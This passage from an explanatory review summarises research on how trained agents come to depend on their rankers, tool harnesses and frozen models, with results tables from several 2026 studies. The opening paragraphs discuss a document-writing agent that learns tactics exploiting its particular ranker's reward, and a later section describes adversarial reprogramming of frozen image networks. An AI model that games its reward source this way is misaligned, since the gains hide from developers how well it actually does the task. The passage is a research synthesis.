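Transfer was also uneven, with a win rate of 0.28 from E5 to Contriever and 0.50 from Contriever to E5. Mordo and colleagues suggest that agents learn more general lessons from some rankers than from others. But only one agent was trained per ranker, so the Contriever run may simply have gone better. The Contriever agent's win rate with Contriever itself would help to settle this, but it wasn't published. Chance in the contests is a less likely explanation, because the standard error of a win rate would be at most 0.07 even if all 30 rounds of a contest counted as a single observation.

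A document writer depends much more on its ranker than a search agent does on its search engine, mainly because their rewards come from different sources. A search agent is rewarded for matching a reference answer, which doesn't depend on the engine. If a query suits some quirk of E5 but retrieves useless passages, the agent gains nothing. A document writer's reward is the ranker's output, so the writer benefits from learning anything that raises its ranking. In this respect the ranker is more like the frozen judges discussed in the previous section than like a search tool.

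Ranking first also leaves much less room for error. A search agent receives three passages at a time and can usually search again, so two engines can order their results quite differently and both supply the fact it needs. The competing documents, by contrast, all start from the same relevant text, and small differences in wording may decide which comes first, which is where two rankers are most likely to disagree. Second place counts as a complete loss, so the win rate can fall by half when the documents have become only slightly less suited to the ranker.

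The E5 agent's large losses when its ranker was replaced don't prove that it was exploiting a flaw. With the ranker it trained with, it wrote first-round documents that were significantly more relevant than those of its untrained rivals, and through most rounds its text stayed closer to what the original document supported. When Mordo and colleagues trained the same model on ranked rewrites without any contest, its win rate was 0.29 even with its own ranker. Much of the agent's 0.60 win rate therefore came from learning how to compete, not only from learning about the ranker. Some of those tactics evidently worked only while E5 did the ranking.

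## What happens when the tool interface is replaced?

The lower search limit that cut one agent's score by more than half was part of its harness, which a developer can rewrite without changing the tools. A file editor does the same job if the harness renames it, changes the format of its arguments, or adds text around its output. The harness can also shorten the record of earlier edits or require a plan before the first edit.

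All of these change how a tool is presented but not what it does. An untrained model has to work out how to use each tool from its description. After long training in one harness, a model can do well without using the descriptions, because they never changed during that training.

### Changing one feature at a time

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several such changes separately. They built a database of places in Beijing, replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory, and wrote 12 tools that each do one lookup or calculation. Each question took one to six tool calls. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways, by imitating correct transcripts and by GRPO, and tested it on 880 questions.

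The table shows the share of correct answers after training. A range means that they altered three different tools, one per test.

| Change | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| New keyword for a tool's arguments | 31.8% | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| Results as plain text | 29.3% | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| One tool renamed with synonyms | 24.1–30.0% | 75.5–81.6% | 87.7–91.7% |
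| One tool given a random name | 21.6–23.2% | 60.2–68.4% | 79.2–91.0% |
| Familiar name kept, but its job moved to a new tool | 19.1–22.8% | 40.8–57.1% | 64.3–73.5% |
| Order of lookups reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

The new keyword and the plain-text results made almost no difference, though the change to the results was mild. In Lv and colleagues' example, "location:" becomes "location is". The GRPO model lost at most 12 points with random names such as "Tool_a2fb". The untrained model lost 6 to 8 points with random names, so the GRPO model's loss isn't evidence that it depended much on the old ones. The imitation model lost 14 to 22 points because it depended more on names.

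A misleading tool name hurt performance more than a meaningless one. In the misleading-name test, the familiar tool stayed on the list, but its description now ruled out its old use, and a new tool did the old job. The GRPO model lost 18 to 27 points, and the imitation model still called the old tool much more often than the GRPO model did.

Another kind of change reverses the order of lookups. During training, the tools returned a place's coordinates from its name, its phone number from its coordinates, and its name from its phone number, so getting from a name to a phone number took two calls. After the reversal, a name gave the phone number directly, but finding the coordinates took two calls. Although the documentation described the new order, the GRPO model's score fell from 91.4% to 43.6%. Lv and colleagues report that both trained models often acted as if the old lookups still existed.

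This test went beyond presentation by changing the tools' inputs and outputs, and the untrained model also lost 9 points. But the gap grew much wider with training. After 40 training steps, the GRPO model scored 54.0% with the original order and 37.4% with the reversed one. Over the next 240 steps, its score rose 37 points with the original order but only 6 with the reversed one. The imitation model did worse than the untrained one at three of its four checkpoints, with scores between 13% and 17%.

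Lv and colleagues also tested what happens when a tool fails and a substitute is available. The GRPO model answered 50% to 69% of questions correctly when the tool returned nothing, and 54% to 76% when it returned an unavailability error. When the error included the substitute's name, the model answered 89% to 90% correctly.

### Building 243 harnesses

Moving to a new harness usually changes many features at once. Bai and colleagues studied this in October 2026 using systematically varied harnesses. They started with a basic version of each of a harness's five parts and had Claude Opus 4.7 write two alternatives to each, without changing the task or what the tools do.

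| Part | Basic version | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | The same rules inside a product description | The same rules inside a story with roles |
| Tool interface | Original names | Related names, plus dummy tools | Meaningless names, plus dummy tools |
| Format of results | Raw output | Added server details | Added XML-style details, such as running time |
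| Context management | Full history | Summary plus the last five turns | Summary in a separate file plus the last three turns |
| Workflow | No set procedure | Plan first | Plan first, then check progress every three steps |

Three versions of each of five parts give 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. Bai and colleagues trained on 18 of them, chosen so that every pair of versions from different parts appears equally often. For example, the meaningless tool names appear in two harnesses with the full history and two with each kind of summary.

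Any two parts have 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of versions, so the number of harnesses in a balanced set must be a multiple of nine. A result from the theory of experimental design also requires at least 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 harnesses. The smallest size that meets both conditions is 18. In the chosen set, each version appears in six harnesses and each pair of versions from different parts appears in two.

Each training task ran in two of the 18 harnesses, in successive training steps. The training program picked one harness at random and then the one most similar to it. In the list that Bai and colleagues published, each harness differs from its closest match in two of the five parts.

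They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on a collection of 13,500 office-style tasks for 300 steps of 128 attempts each. For comparison, they trained other copies for just as long in a single "home" harness, which is made up of the five basic versions and is one of the 18.

The models were tested in 18 new combinations of parts and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which had been kept out of training. The model trained in 18 harnesses had seen every version of the parts in the new combinations, but not those exact combinations. The model trained only in its home harness had seen just the basic versions, which make up a third of the parts in the test harnesses, so much more of the test was new to it.

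### One training harness or 18?

The clearest results come from the 30-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO and tested on ClawGym-Bench, a set of office-style tasks.

| Training | Home harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 34.80% | 37.56% |
| Home harness only | 59.82% | 48.12% | 46.02% |
| 18 harnesses | 59.63% | 58.60% | 49.62% |

Training in the home harness also raised scores in the others, by 13.3 points in the unseen combinations and 8.5 points in Claude Code. But swapping the harness lowered scores substantially, by 11.7 points for the unseen combinations and 13.8 points for Claude Code.

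The model trained in 18 harnesses scored only 1 point lower in the unseen combinations than in the home harness. Those combinations are therefore not much harder for a model with suitable training, so most of the 11.7-point loss must come from training in only one harness.

Even the model trained in 18 harnesses scored 10 points lower in Claude Code than in the harnesses it was trained in. Claude Code doesn't seem especially hard for this model, since the untrained version scored slightly higher there than in the 18 unseen combinations. Much of the benefit of varied training apparently applied only to the kinds of variation the model had trained with. Training a model in Claude Code would show how many of the 10 points better training could recover, but Bai and colleagues didn't do this.

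With PPO, training in 18 harnesses gave a smaller advantage on the unseen combinations. The same 30-billion-parameter model scored 48.3%, compared with 44.2% after training in one harness.

In two cases, a model trained with GRPO in the home harness scored lower in Claude Code than the untrained model did. The smaller model's score fell by one point on JobBench-Easy, a benchmark of professional tasks, as mentioned earlier. The larger model's score fell from 51.5% to 50.3% on PinchBench, which includes research, coding and scheduling. The PinchBench drop could also be chance, but it still needs explaining because the same model had gained 5.4 points in the unseen combinations, and the model trained in 18 harnesses reached 59.8% in Claude Code. Training in the home harness evidently helped the model in other harnesses of the same design but not in Claude Code.

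Training in 18 harnesses beat training in the home harness in all 24 comparisons, which covered two models, two algorithms and three benchmarks, though one margin was less than a tenth of a point. The comparisons come from only four pairs of training runs, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be.

Bai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate transcripts from the unseen combinations for six skills. Training in 18 harnesses most improved the models' ability to keep track of progress, follow required procedures and recover from errors. It improved their reading of tool output relatively little, which fits the small effect of output layout in Lv and colleagues' tests. Memory handling and workflow may therefore account for more of the loss than names and formats do. Scores for each test harness would help settle this, but Bai and colleagues published only the average over all 18.

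The size of the advantage depends on the home harness. Bai and colleagues also trained the smaller model separately in each of three other harnesses. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks.

| Training | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Home harness only | 31.1% | 28.6% |
| Harness with heavy summarizing, planning and progress checks | 35.8% | 36.1% |
| Harness with light summarizing and no set procedure | 33.5% | 33.1% |
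| Harness with full history and planning | 35.2% | 32.7% |
| 18 harnesses | 40.9% | 37.2% |

The home harness was the worst of the four to train in. In Claude Code, training in 18 harnesses beat training in the home harness by 8.6 points, but beat training in the best single harness by only 1.1. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, Claude Code and similar harnesses also commonly compress the history. This may be why practice with heavy summarizing helped. In the unseen combinations, training in 18 harnesses beat training in the best single harness by 5 points.

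A developer who knows which harness a model will run in may therefore get much of the benefit by training in a similarly demanding one. Training in a real product's harness isn't necessarily better than training in an artificial one. When Bai and colleagues trained the smaller model with GRPO in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it averaged 33.4% in Claude Code, higher than after training in the home harness but lower than after training in the best artificial harness.

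### Why 18 harnesses did better than 243

Bai and colleagues also trained the smaller model on all 243 harnesses with the same number of attempts. It did worse than the model trained on 18, even though it had trained on the 18 test combinations. They conclude that covering every combination isn't enough when the training budget is fixed, and that how the harnesses are organized also matters.

Part of the explanation may be that the attempts were spread thinly. The budget of 38,400 attempts allows about 2,100 per harness with 18 harnesses, but only 158 with 243. Since GRPO makes eight attempts at each task, 158 attempts cover about 20 tasks. However, a model trained on all 243 harnesses still uses each separate version in about a third of its attempts, the same share as with 18. Thin coverage should therefore matter mainly if the model has to learn how particular versions work together.

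The rule for pairing harnesses could also have contributed. Among all 243 harnesses, each one's closest match differs from it in only one part, so each task would have run in two nearly identical harnesses instead of two that differ in two parts.

Too large a difference between harnesses also seems unhelpful. When Bai and colleagues kept the 18 harnesses but chose each task's second harness at random, the two differed in about 3.5 parts on average, and the model lost 1 to 3 points. Running each task in four harnesses instead of two also lowered the scores.

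A random set of 18 harnesses did clearly worse than the balanced set. On ClawGym-Bench, it scored 47.9% in the unseen combinations and 42.8% in Claude Code, compared with 52.8% and 45.4% for the balanced set. The losses on PinchBench were similar, at 5.0 and 2.7 points. A random set of that size almost always includes every version of every part but typically misses about ten of the 90 pairs.

Three harnesses that together contained every version once did about as well as the 18 random ones. On unseen combinations, they were slightly ahead on ClawGym-Bench and behind on PinchBench. The number of harnesses by itself therefore explains little of the benefit.

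Some of these differences may be noise, since training runs can vary by several points. As a control, Bai and colleagues compared running each task twice in the same harness with running it once. Repetition raised the score in the unseen combinations by 1.6 points on ClawGym-Bench but lowered it by 3.9 on PinchBench, and there is no obvious reason for the scores to move in opposite directions. If this is ordinary variation between runs, the 1-to-3-point drop from random pairing could also be chance. The gain from using three harnesses instead of one is much less likely to be chance on ClawGym-Bench, where it was 11.4 points in the unseen combinations.

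### Training in the harnesses of real products

The 243 harnesses are variations on one design. In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead trained models in three separately developed harnesses, which were OpenClaw, its lighter version ZeroClaw, and OpenAI's coding harness Codex. They first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate a stronger model's successful transcripts, then trained it with GRPO. They trained one copy only in ZeroClaw and another in all three harnesses, using the same tasks and method.

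They tested both on ClawEval, a set of everyday tasks such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket. The figures in brackets are percentage-point gains over the untrained model.

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% (+13.5) | 14.7% (+3.3) | 16.8% (+4.6) |
| All three | 48.5% (+16.0) | 20.9% (+9.5) | 32.5% (+20.3) |

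The model trained in ZeroClaw scored 29 points lower in Codex than in ZeroClaw. But the untrained model's score was already 20 points lower in Codex, so training accounts for only 9 of those points. In relative terms, training raised the score almost as much in Codex (38%) as in ZeroClaw (42%), and it raised the score in OpenClaw by 29%. Unlike in the PinchBench case above, training in one harness improved the model's scores in both of the others.

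The model trained in all three harnesses scored nearly twice as high in Codex as the one trained only in ZeroClaw. One likely reason is that the harnesses present tools differently. ZeroClaw lets developers add the benchmark's tools directly. OpenClaw and Codex don't easily support this, so Yu and colleagues described the tools in separate instruction files. A model trained only in ZeroClaw would have had no practice working from those files.

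OpenClaw remained difficult even with training. Yu and colleagues point out that it uses much longer prompts than the other harnesses. Imitation raised the OpenClaw score from 11.4% to 16.7%, and reinforcement learning added only 4.2 points. In Codex, imitation raised the score from 12.2% to 21.1%, and reinforcement learning added 11.4 points.

It isn't entirely clear which harnesses the "all three" model trained in. Its scores are identical to those of the team's main model, which also trained in a fourth harness, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. The gains may therefore come from four harnesses rather than three, though this wouldn't change the main finding.

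### Other attempts to vary the harness

The coding model KAT-Coder-V2.5 was trained with varied harnesses. Its training data includes random changes to tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompts, as well as added faults such as missing packages, failed commands and cut-off output. Its reinforcement learning combines a simple harness that keeps the full history with several more complex ones, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw.

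They warn that a model trained on one tool-call format makes many more calls that the harness can't read when the format changes. They also argue that useful variety among harnesses matters more than their number, which fits the results with the random 18 and the full 243. But the report doesn't compare the model with a version trained without this variety. And most of the tests use Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, so the model's good scores don't show how well it would work in an unfamiliar one.

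Bai and colleagues cite this report and *ClawGym II* (2026), which several of them co-wrote, as earlier work on varying the harness. Their main contribution is to control which parts change and to test the trained models on combinations left out of training.

Variety can also help a model that learns by imitation. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of their example transcripts by adding unexpected tool results, impossible tasks, and new names and descriptions for tools. In their summary of results, this reduced the loss caused by reversing the lookups from 28.0 points to 9.8. The new names and descriptions alone reduced it to 10.6, even though they didn't change the order of the lookups. Training on varied descriptions may have made the model rely more on the documentation. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the detailed results put the loss without the altered transcripts at 42.6 points,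 not 28.0.

### Why did variety cost so little?

Spreading the training over 18 harnesses lowered the larger model's score in the home harness by only 0.2 points, even though only about an eighteenth of the training attempts used that harness. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the model trained in all three harnesses scored 2.5 points higher in ZeroClaw than the one trained only in ZeroClaw, though a difference that small could be chance.

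One reason is probably that the model can tell the harnesses apart. Its prompt contains the tool names and instructions, so it can learn a suitable response to each harness, like the model in the invented two-engine example that could recognize its engines.

The harnesses also call for many of the same skills, such as finding the right file or working out what a task requires. Training in one harness can therefore improve the score in another, and training time has to be divided between them only to teach the names, formats and procedures particular to each.

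The home harness was also fairly easy to return to because it has clear tool names, no dummy tools and a full history. A model that has learned to work from summaries should have little trouble with the full history. Each of the basic versions also appeared in a third of the training attempts, so the model had far more relevant practice than the share of attempts using the complete home harness suggests.

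The loss in performance might have been larger with a more complex home harness. Bai and colleagues trained models in OpenClaw alone but tested them only in Claude Code. Without those models' scores in OpenClaw, we can't tell how much performance a developer would lose there by training in many harnesses instead. The 0.2-point figure comes from one model size, one algorithm and one benchmark.

All of the trained models in these controlled comparisons were fairly small (4 billion to 30 billion parameters), and the 30-billion-parameter models use only about 3 billion at a time. A larger model might follow unfamiliar documentation better, and would then lose less performance when the single harness it was trained in is replaced. It could also have more capacity to learn the details of that harness, which would increase the loss.

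The researchers were also testing their own methods. Several of those who ran the 18-harness experiment had helped build its training tasks and ClawGym-Bench. The model trained in 18 harnesses also did better on PinchBench and JobBench-Easy, which came from other teams, but its lead over the model trained in the home harness was often smaller there. For the larger model with GRPO, the lead was 10.5 points on ClawGym-Bench in the unseen combinations, but 4.5 on PinchBench and 0.7 on JobBench-Easy.

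## How closely are deployed coding agents tied to their own tools?

Anyone with access to a commercial coding model can run it in a different harness, but outsiders seldom know which harness its developer used in training. Bai and colleagues could compare copies of one model that differed only in their training harness. A deployed model usually has no such copy, and no version from before it learned to use tools, so a test that swaps its harness lacks both controls.

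If a model does better in one harness than in another, there are three likely explanations. The model may have trained with that harness or a similar one. The harness may be better for almost any model. Or the other harness may be too complicated for a weak model to follow, however that model was trained.

### What the developers say

OpenAI's coding models edit files with apply_patch, a tool that takes a block of text listing the lines to add and remove. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide to a coding model from early 2026, strongly recommends OpenAI's exact version of the tool because the company trained the model to excel at that format. According to OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, developers don't need to describe the tool's input, since the model can already write it.

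The guide also covers details that look arbitrary. It recommends shortening long tool output to 10,000 tokens by removing the middle, because that format is familiar to the model. OpenAI trained the model mainly with a terminal, so a separate tool for listing files works best if its name, arguments and output resemble the terminal command's. But for a tool that searches by meaning, the guide recommends making the results look different from ordinary text-search results, so that the model doesn't revert to its usual text-search behavior.

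OpenAI says that other custom tools can work but need more tuning. At least one behavior was easy to change. The model stopped running the version-control program git in the terminal once it had a separate git tool and was told to use only that. For the earlier GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI (2025) advised developers to remove every tool except a terminal and apply_patch.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the input formats of the company's terminal and text editor tools as "trained-in". Anthropic says it optimized Claude on thousands of successful transcripts with these exact formats, and that Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Anthropic has also changed the editor along with the models. Its *Text editor tool* lists separate versions for Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7 and the Claude 4 models, and the Claude 4 version has no undo command.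 Anthropic warned that older versions might not work with newer models.

These statements are good evidence that the models were exposed to these tools in training, but they include no figures on how much worse the models do with custom tools. Both companies also have a commercial reason to recommend their own tools. Anthropic says that most tool calls go to tools its customers defined, so Claude must often work with unfamiliar ones.

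### A small model in a simpler harness

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in different harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B solved 8.3% of the tasks in one harness and 37.2% in another, while the much larger MiniMax-M2.5 solved 66.5% in both.

The harness with the low score, R2E-Gym, prescribes a detailed workflow, has one file editor with many functions, and requires the model to call a special tool when it finishes. Qwen3.5-4B reached the turn limit in about 96% of its attempts, often without calling that tool. Kim and colleagues then built a simpler harness called Leaf, which has a short prompt and five tools. The tools' names and basic formats follow some of those in Claude Code. An attempt ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

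Kim and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-4B may have seen Claude Code-style tools in training, though its public documentation doesn't establish this. The simpler ending rule might also help any model that forgets to make the final call. But MiniMax-M2.5 gained nothing from the change, which suggests that the small model's limits were important. (MiniMax-M2.5 may also have practised with both kinds of harness.)

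Adding only the final call to Leaf would test the effect of the ending rule, and changing only its tools' names to equally clear but unfamiliar ones would test the effect of exposure. Kim and colleagues then trained the model in Leaf by reinforcement learning, which raised its score to 61.5%. They also evaluated it in Leaf, so running the trained model in R2E-Gym would show how much of the gain carries over.

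### Different tools for the same edit

Training exposure can't explain success with a tool that no model has seen before. Can Bölük (_can1357), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, tested one in February 2026. He introduced small bugs into files from React, a library for building web pages, and asked 16 models to fix them. There were 180 tasks, with three runs of each, and three ways to edit a file:

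- Patch, the format that apply_patch uses.
- Replace, in which the model quotes the old text exactly and supplies the new text. Claude Code works this way, and an edit fails if the model gets a single space wrong.
- Hashline, Bölük's own invention, which labels every line with a short code so that the model can refer to a line without retyping it.

Patch was the worst edit format for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2%. Hashline did at least as well as replace for most models, and the weakest models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1 completed 6.7% of tasks with patch and 68.3% with hashline.

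Hashline's results suggest that its gains come from better design, especially for weak models. The failures with patch could come partly from lack of exposure, since the format is OpenAI's own, but patch also has strict rules that any model might break. Bölük guesses that OpenAI's servers steer its models' output to fit the format, but he offers no evidence. The test also covers only mechanical bugs in single files, and its author designed the winning tool.

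A developer can also adapt the component to the model. Bölük writes that the code editor company Cursor trained a separate 70-billion-parameter model just to merge draft edits into files. The coding model then has less need to master an exact edit format.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six sets of tools with similar capabilities. Three models attempted 65 repair tasks ten times with each set. Each model solved a similar share of tasks with every set, but its consistency across attempts varied. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, adding simple tools for searching, viewing and editing to a plain terminal raised the chance that nine attempts at a task would all succeed from 2.0% to 9.4%. For groups of five, seven and nine attempts, the chance that all would succeed rose by about 1 percentage point for Kimi K2.5 and 2 to 3 points for Claude Sonnet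 4.5.

All three models benefited, and the weakest benefited most, so better design and weak models' limits are both plausible causes. Claude's smaller gain is weak evidence about exposure, because Claude may have been familiar with both sets of tools. Anthropic's text editor has similar commands, and Anthropic also trains Claude on the terminal.

### Every model in every harness

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) ran three models in six harnesses on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the number of tasks solved, with the harnesses ordered by average.

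| Harness | Average | Devstral Small | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 54 | 42 | 63 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 44 | 51 | 61 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.7 | 22 | 49 | 57 |
| SWE-agent | 34.7 | 31 | 51 | 22 |
| Agentless | 26.3 | 17 | 23 | 39 |
| AutoCodeRover | 24.7 | 27 | 28 | 19 |

Each model's scores with its best and worst harnesses differ by 28 to 44 points. We can estimate how much depends on the pairing by predicting each score from the averages for its harness and its model. SWE-agent should then solve about 39 tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 36 with GLM-4.7-Flash, but it solved 22 and 51. By this calculation, the harness averages account for 56% of the variation among the 18 scores, the model averages for 10%, and the pairings for 34%. Zhao and colleagues ran each pairing only once, but chance would probably explain less than a fifth of the variation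 attributed to pairings.

Mistral AI developed Devstral Small with the maintainers of OpenHands, making it one of the few models with a known connection to a harness. Devstral did best in OpenHands, 26 points above its average in the other five harnesses. But Qwen3-Coder-Next also had a 23-point advantage in OpenHands, so much of Devstral's lead may come from OpenHands being a good harness. Compared with OpenCode, the other strong harness, OpenHands solved 10 more tasks with Devstral, 2 more with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 9 fewer with GLM-4.7-Flash. This suggests some fit between Devstral and OpenHands, though a 10-task difference from single runs is weak evidence.

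Some of the largest gaps may come from the experimental setup. Zhao and colleagues left out testing stages that AutoCodeRover and Agentless normally include, and the harnesses had different run-length limits. In SWE-agent, 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures were attempts that stalled, went in circles or ran out of budget. The model's developers report a far smaller spread, with scores between 70.6% and 71.3% in three harnesses.

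### Is a harness swap different from a rerun?

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a terminal. They also repeated runs without changing anything, to see how much scores vary by chance. On the 45 hardest usable tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as a simple rerun, while switching models changed 26%.

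They also ran four of the models on about 445 other tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

These results conflict less with Zhao's than they seem to. Both studies include OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and in Zhao's table those two are within 4 points of each other for two of the three models. For the third model, Devstral, they are 22 points apart.

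Liu and Han found some larger differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses. OpenCode cuts off very long replies without asking the model to continue, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. This can happen with any model that writes very long replies, whatever harnesses it was trained with. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

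A developer's own harness gave its model little or no advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which could be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 hard tasks with DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 with the other three harnesses.

Liu and Han also removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 then solved 36 and 37 hard tasks in two runs, compared with 35 or 36 with the tools. The model could still edit files through the terminal, which Anthropic also trains it on, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim. OpenCode's editing tools are a better test, and Opus 5.5 did well in that harness, but it had a terminal there too.

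### One change that helped four models

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Sydney Lewis, 2026) reports a harness change that helped all four models tested. This result would be less likely if a model's fit to its training harness explained most harness effects, because a change that helped one model would then often fail with others.

The basic version of Lewis's harness keeps the whole history in the context window (the text the model can take in at once) and stops when the window is full. The modified version shortens old tool results once the window is half full. It keeps the newest four results complete and only the beginning and end of earlier ones, cutting more from the oldest. It also prompts the model to try something else after repeated failures and prevents a few predictable command problems.

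Lewis first tested the change on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with small context windows of about 20,000 to 49,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved, basic | Solved, modified | Failing tests repaired, basic | Failing tests repaired, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 43 | 72 | 28% | 49% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 31 | 72 | 15% | 33% |
| FeatureBench | 183 | 2 | 3 | 11% | 20% |

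Lewis then froze the settings and ran three more models of different designs on the same 169 tasks with the smallest window. Both measures improved for every model. All four models are unlikely to have trained with this particular way of shortening results. A simpler explanation is that the basic harness ran out of space and the modified one didn't, which would help any model on a long task.

The advantage depends on that shortage of space. With a window of 262,144 tokens, Qwen3.6 got similar results with the two versions on both SWE-bench sets, although it still repaired more tests on FeatureBench with the modified one. Lewis chose the settings partly from earlier runs on the same families of benchmarks, so they may suit those tasks unusually well. The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most.

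### Separating the three explanations

The best comparison would train copies of one model in each of two harnesses, with the same tasks and the same amount of training, and then test every copy in both. Repeating this with a larger model from the same family would show whether the small model's limits matter. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Small copies | Large copies |
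|---|---|---|
| Training exposure | Each does better in the harness it trained in | Each does better in the harness it trained in |
| Better harness | Both do better in the same harness | Both do better in the same harness |
| Weak model's limits | Both do better in the simpler harness | Little difference |

Real results could be a mixture. If so, comparing averages, as was done earlier for search engines, would show how much of the difference comes from fit.

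For a closed commercial model, only the developer can run this test, because it requires a copy from before the tool training. Outsiders could run a narrower test by keeping the apply_patch format but replacing its fixed phrases, such as "Begin Patch", with equally clear ones and explaining the new version fully in the prompt. The task would be no harder and the tool no worse, so a large drop in score would point to training exposure. Testing Anthropic's claim would require a custom editor with the same functions as Anthropic's own but different command names, and no terminal for the model to fall back on.

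## What changes when the fixed component is another model?

A file editor only edits files and a search engine only returns documents, whatever a model sends them. A frozen neural network can do much more, including tasks it wasn't trained for, if it gets a suitable input. A model trained to work with such a network can therefore adapt to many more details of the network's behavior, and may lose more when a developer replaces the network.

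### An image classifier that counts squares

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed an extreme example of this range in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They took six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and kept the weights fixed. The new task was to count the white squares in a small picture.

Elsayed and colleagues placed the picture, 36 pixels wide, in the centre of an image 299 pixels wide. Training changed only the roughly 264,000 colour values in the frame around it. The networks could only answer with an ImageNet category, so they used the first ten categories to stand for the numbers one to ten, with "white shark" meaning three squares and "ostrich" meaning ten.

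The researchers had access to the weights, so they could train the frame by backpropagation, which isn't possible through a search engine. They then put the same trained frame around every test picture. The table shows the range of accuracy across the six networks on this task and three others. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6–99.99% |
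| Recognizing handwritten digits | 95.0–97.5% |
| Recognizing digits after shuffling their pixels | 96.8–97.2% |
| Sorting small photographs into ten new categories | 58.6–69.1% |

The shuffled digits look like noise, so the networks' experience with natural images can't fully explain the results. But the original training did matter. Five of the six networks scored between 10% and 45% on ordinary digits when their weights were random, although the sixth reached 93%. According to *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022), the low scores may have a simple cause, such as badly scaled weights.

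Elsayed and colleagues point out that the trick wouldn't work on a linear network. Its output would be the sum of separate contributions from the picture and the frame, so the frame could favour "ostrich" for every picture but couldn't change how the network processes the squares. Reprogramming depends on how a network nonlinearly combines different parts of its input. This differs from network to network, and the researchers trained a separate frame for each one.

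### Moving a soft prompt to another model

Language models allow something similar. A language model first converts each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers. A *soft prompt* is a set of vectors that developers train directly and place in the model's input while the model's weights stay fixed. These vectors needn't match any real words. Instead of choosing a token from a fixed vocabulary, developers can freely adjust every number in a vector, which may contain thousands.

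In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to move soft prompts from RoBERTa-Large (330 million parameters) to T5-XXL (11 billion). They considered it infeasible to reuse the vectors directly because the two models represent words differently, so they trained a small network, called a projector, to convert prompts for one model into prompts for the other.

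They trained the projector in two ways. The first made the converted prompt numerically close to one trained on T5 for the same task. The second adjusted the projector until the converted prompt worked well on T5. The table gives T5's accuracy with different prompts. In the laptop, IMDB and SST-2 tasks, T5 has to judge whether a review is positive or negative (the laptop task also has a middle category). In MNLI and SNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

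| Prompt used with T5 | Laptop | IMDB | SST-2 | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 19.8% | 49.7% | 49.0% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Trained on T5 for that task | 76.6% | 96.5% | 97.4% | 90.5% | 93.4% |
| Converted, projector matched vectors for laptop | 76.6% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 31.8% | 32.8% |
| Converted, projector trained on laptop task | 80.3% | 82.9% | 89.3% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Converted, projector trained on MNLI task | 19.8% | 49.7% | 48.8% | 89.8% | 88.2% |

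A projector trained to match vectors worked only for the task used to train it, while one trained on the task itself also worked for similar tasks but not for different ones. Su and colleagues take this as proof that practical transfer between models is feasible.

A less encouraging explanation is that the projector trained on laptop reviews may have learned to produce a good review-rating prompt whatever prompt it receives. Su and colleagues found that, within one model, a soft prompt for one kind of review usually works for other kinds. A projector that ignored its input would therefore produce much the same pattern as in the table. Giving the projector random vectors to convert would test this.

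The converted prompts were still useful as starting points. On the laptop task, training a converted prompt further on T5 matched the result of ordinary prompt training in about a sixteenth of the time.

### Why the nearest words can mislead

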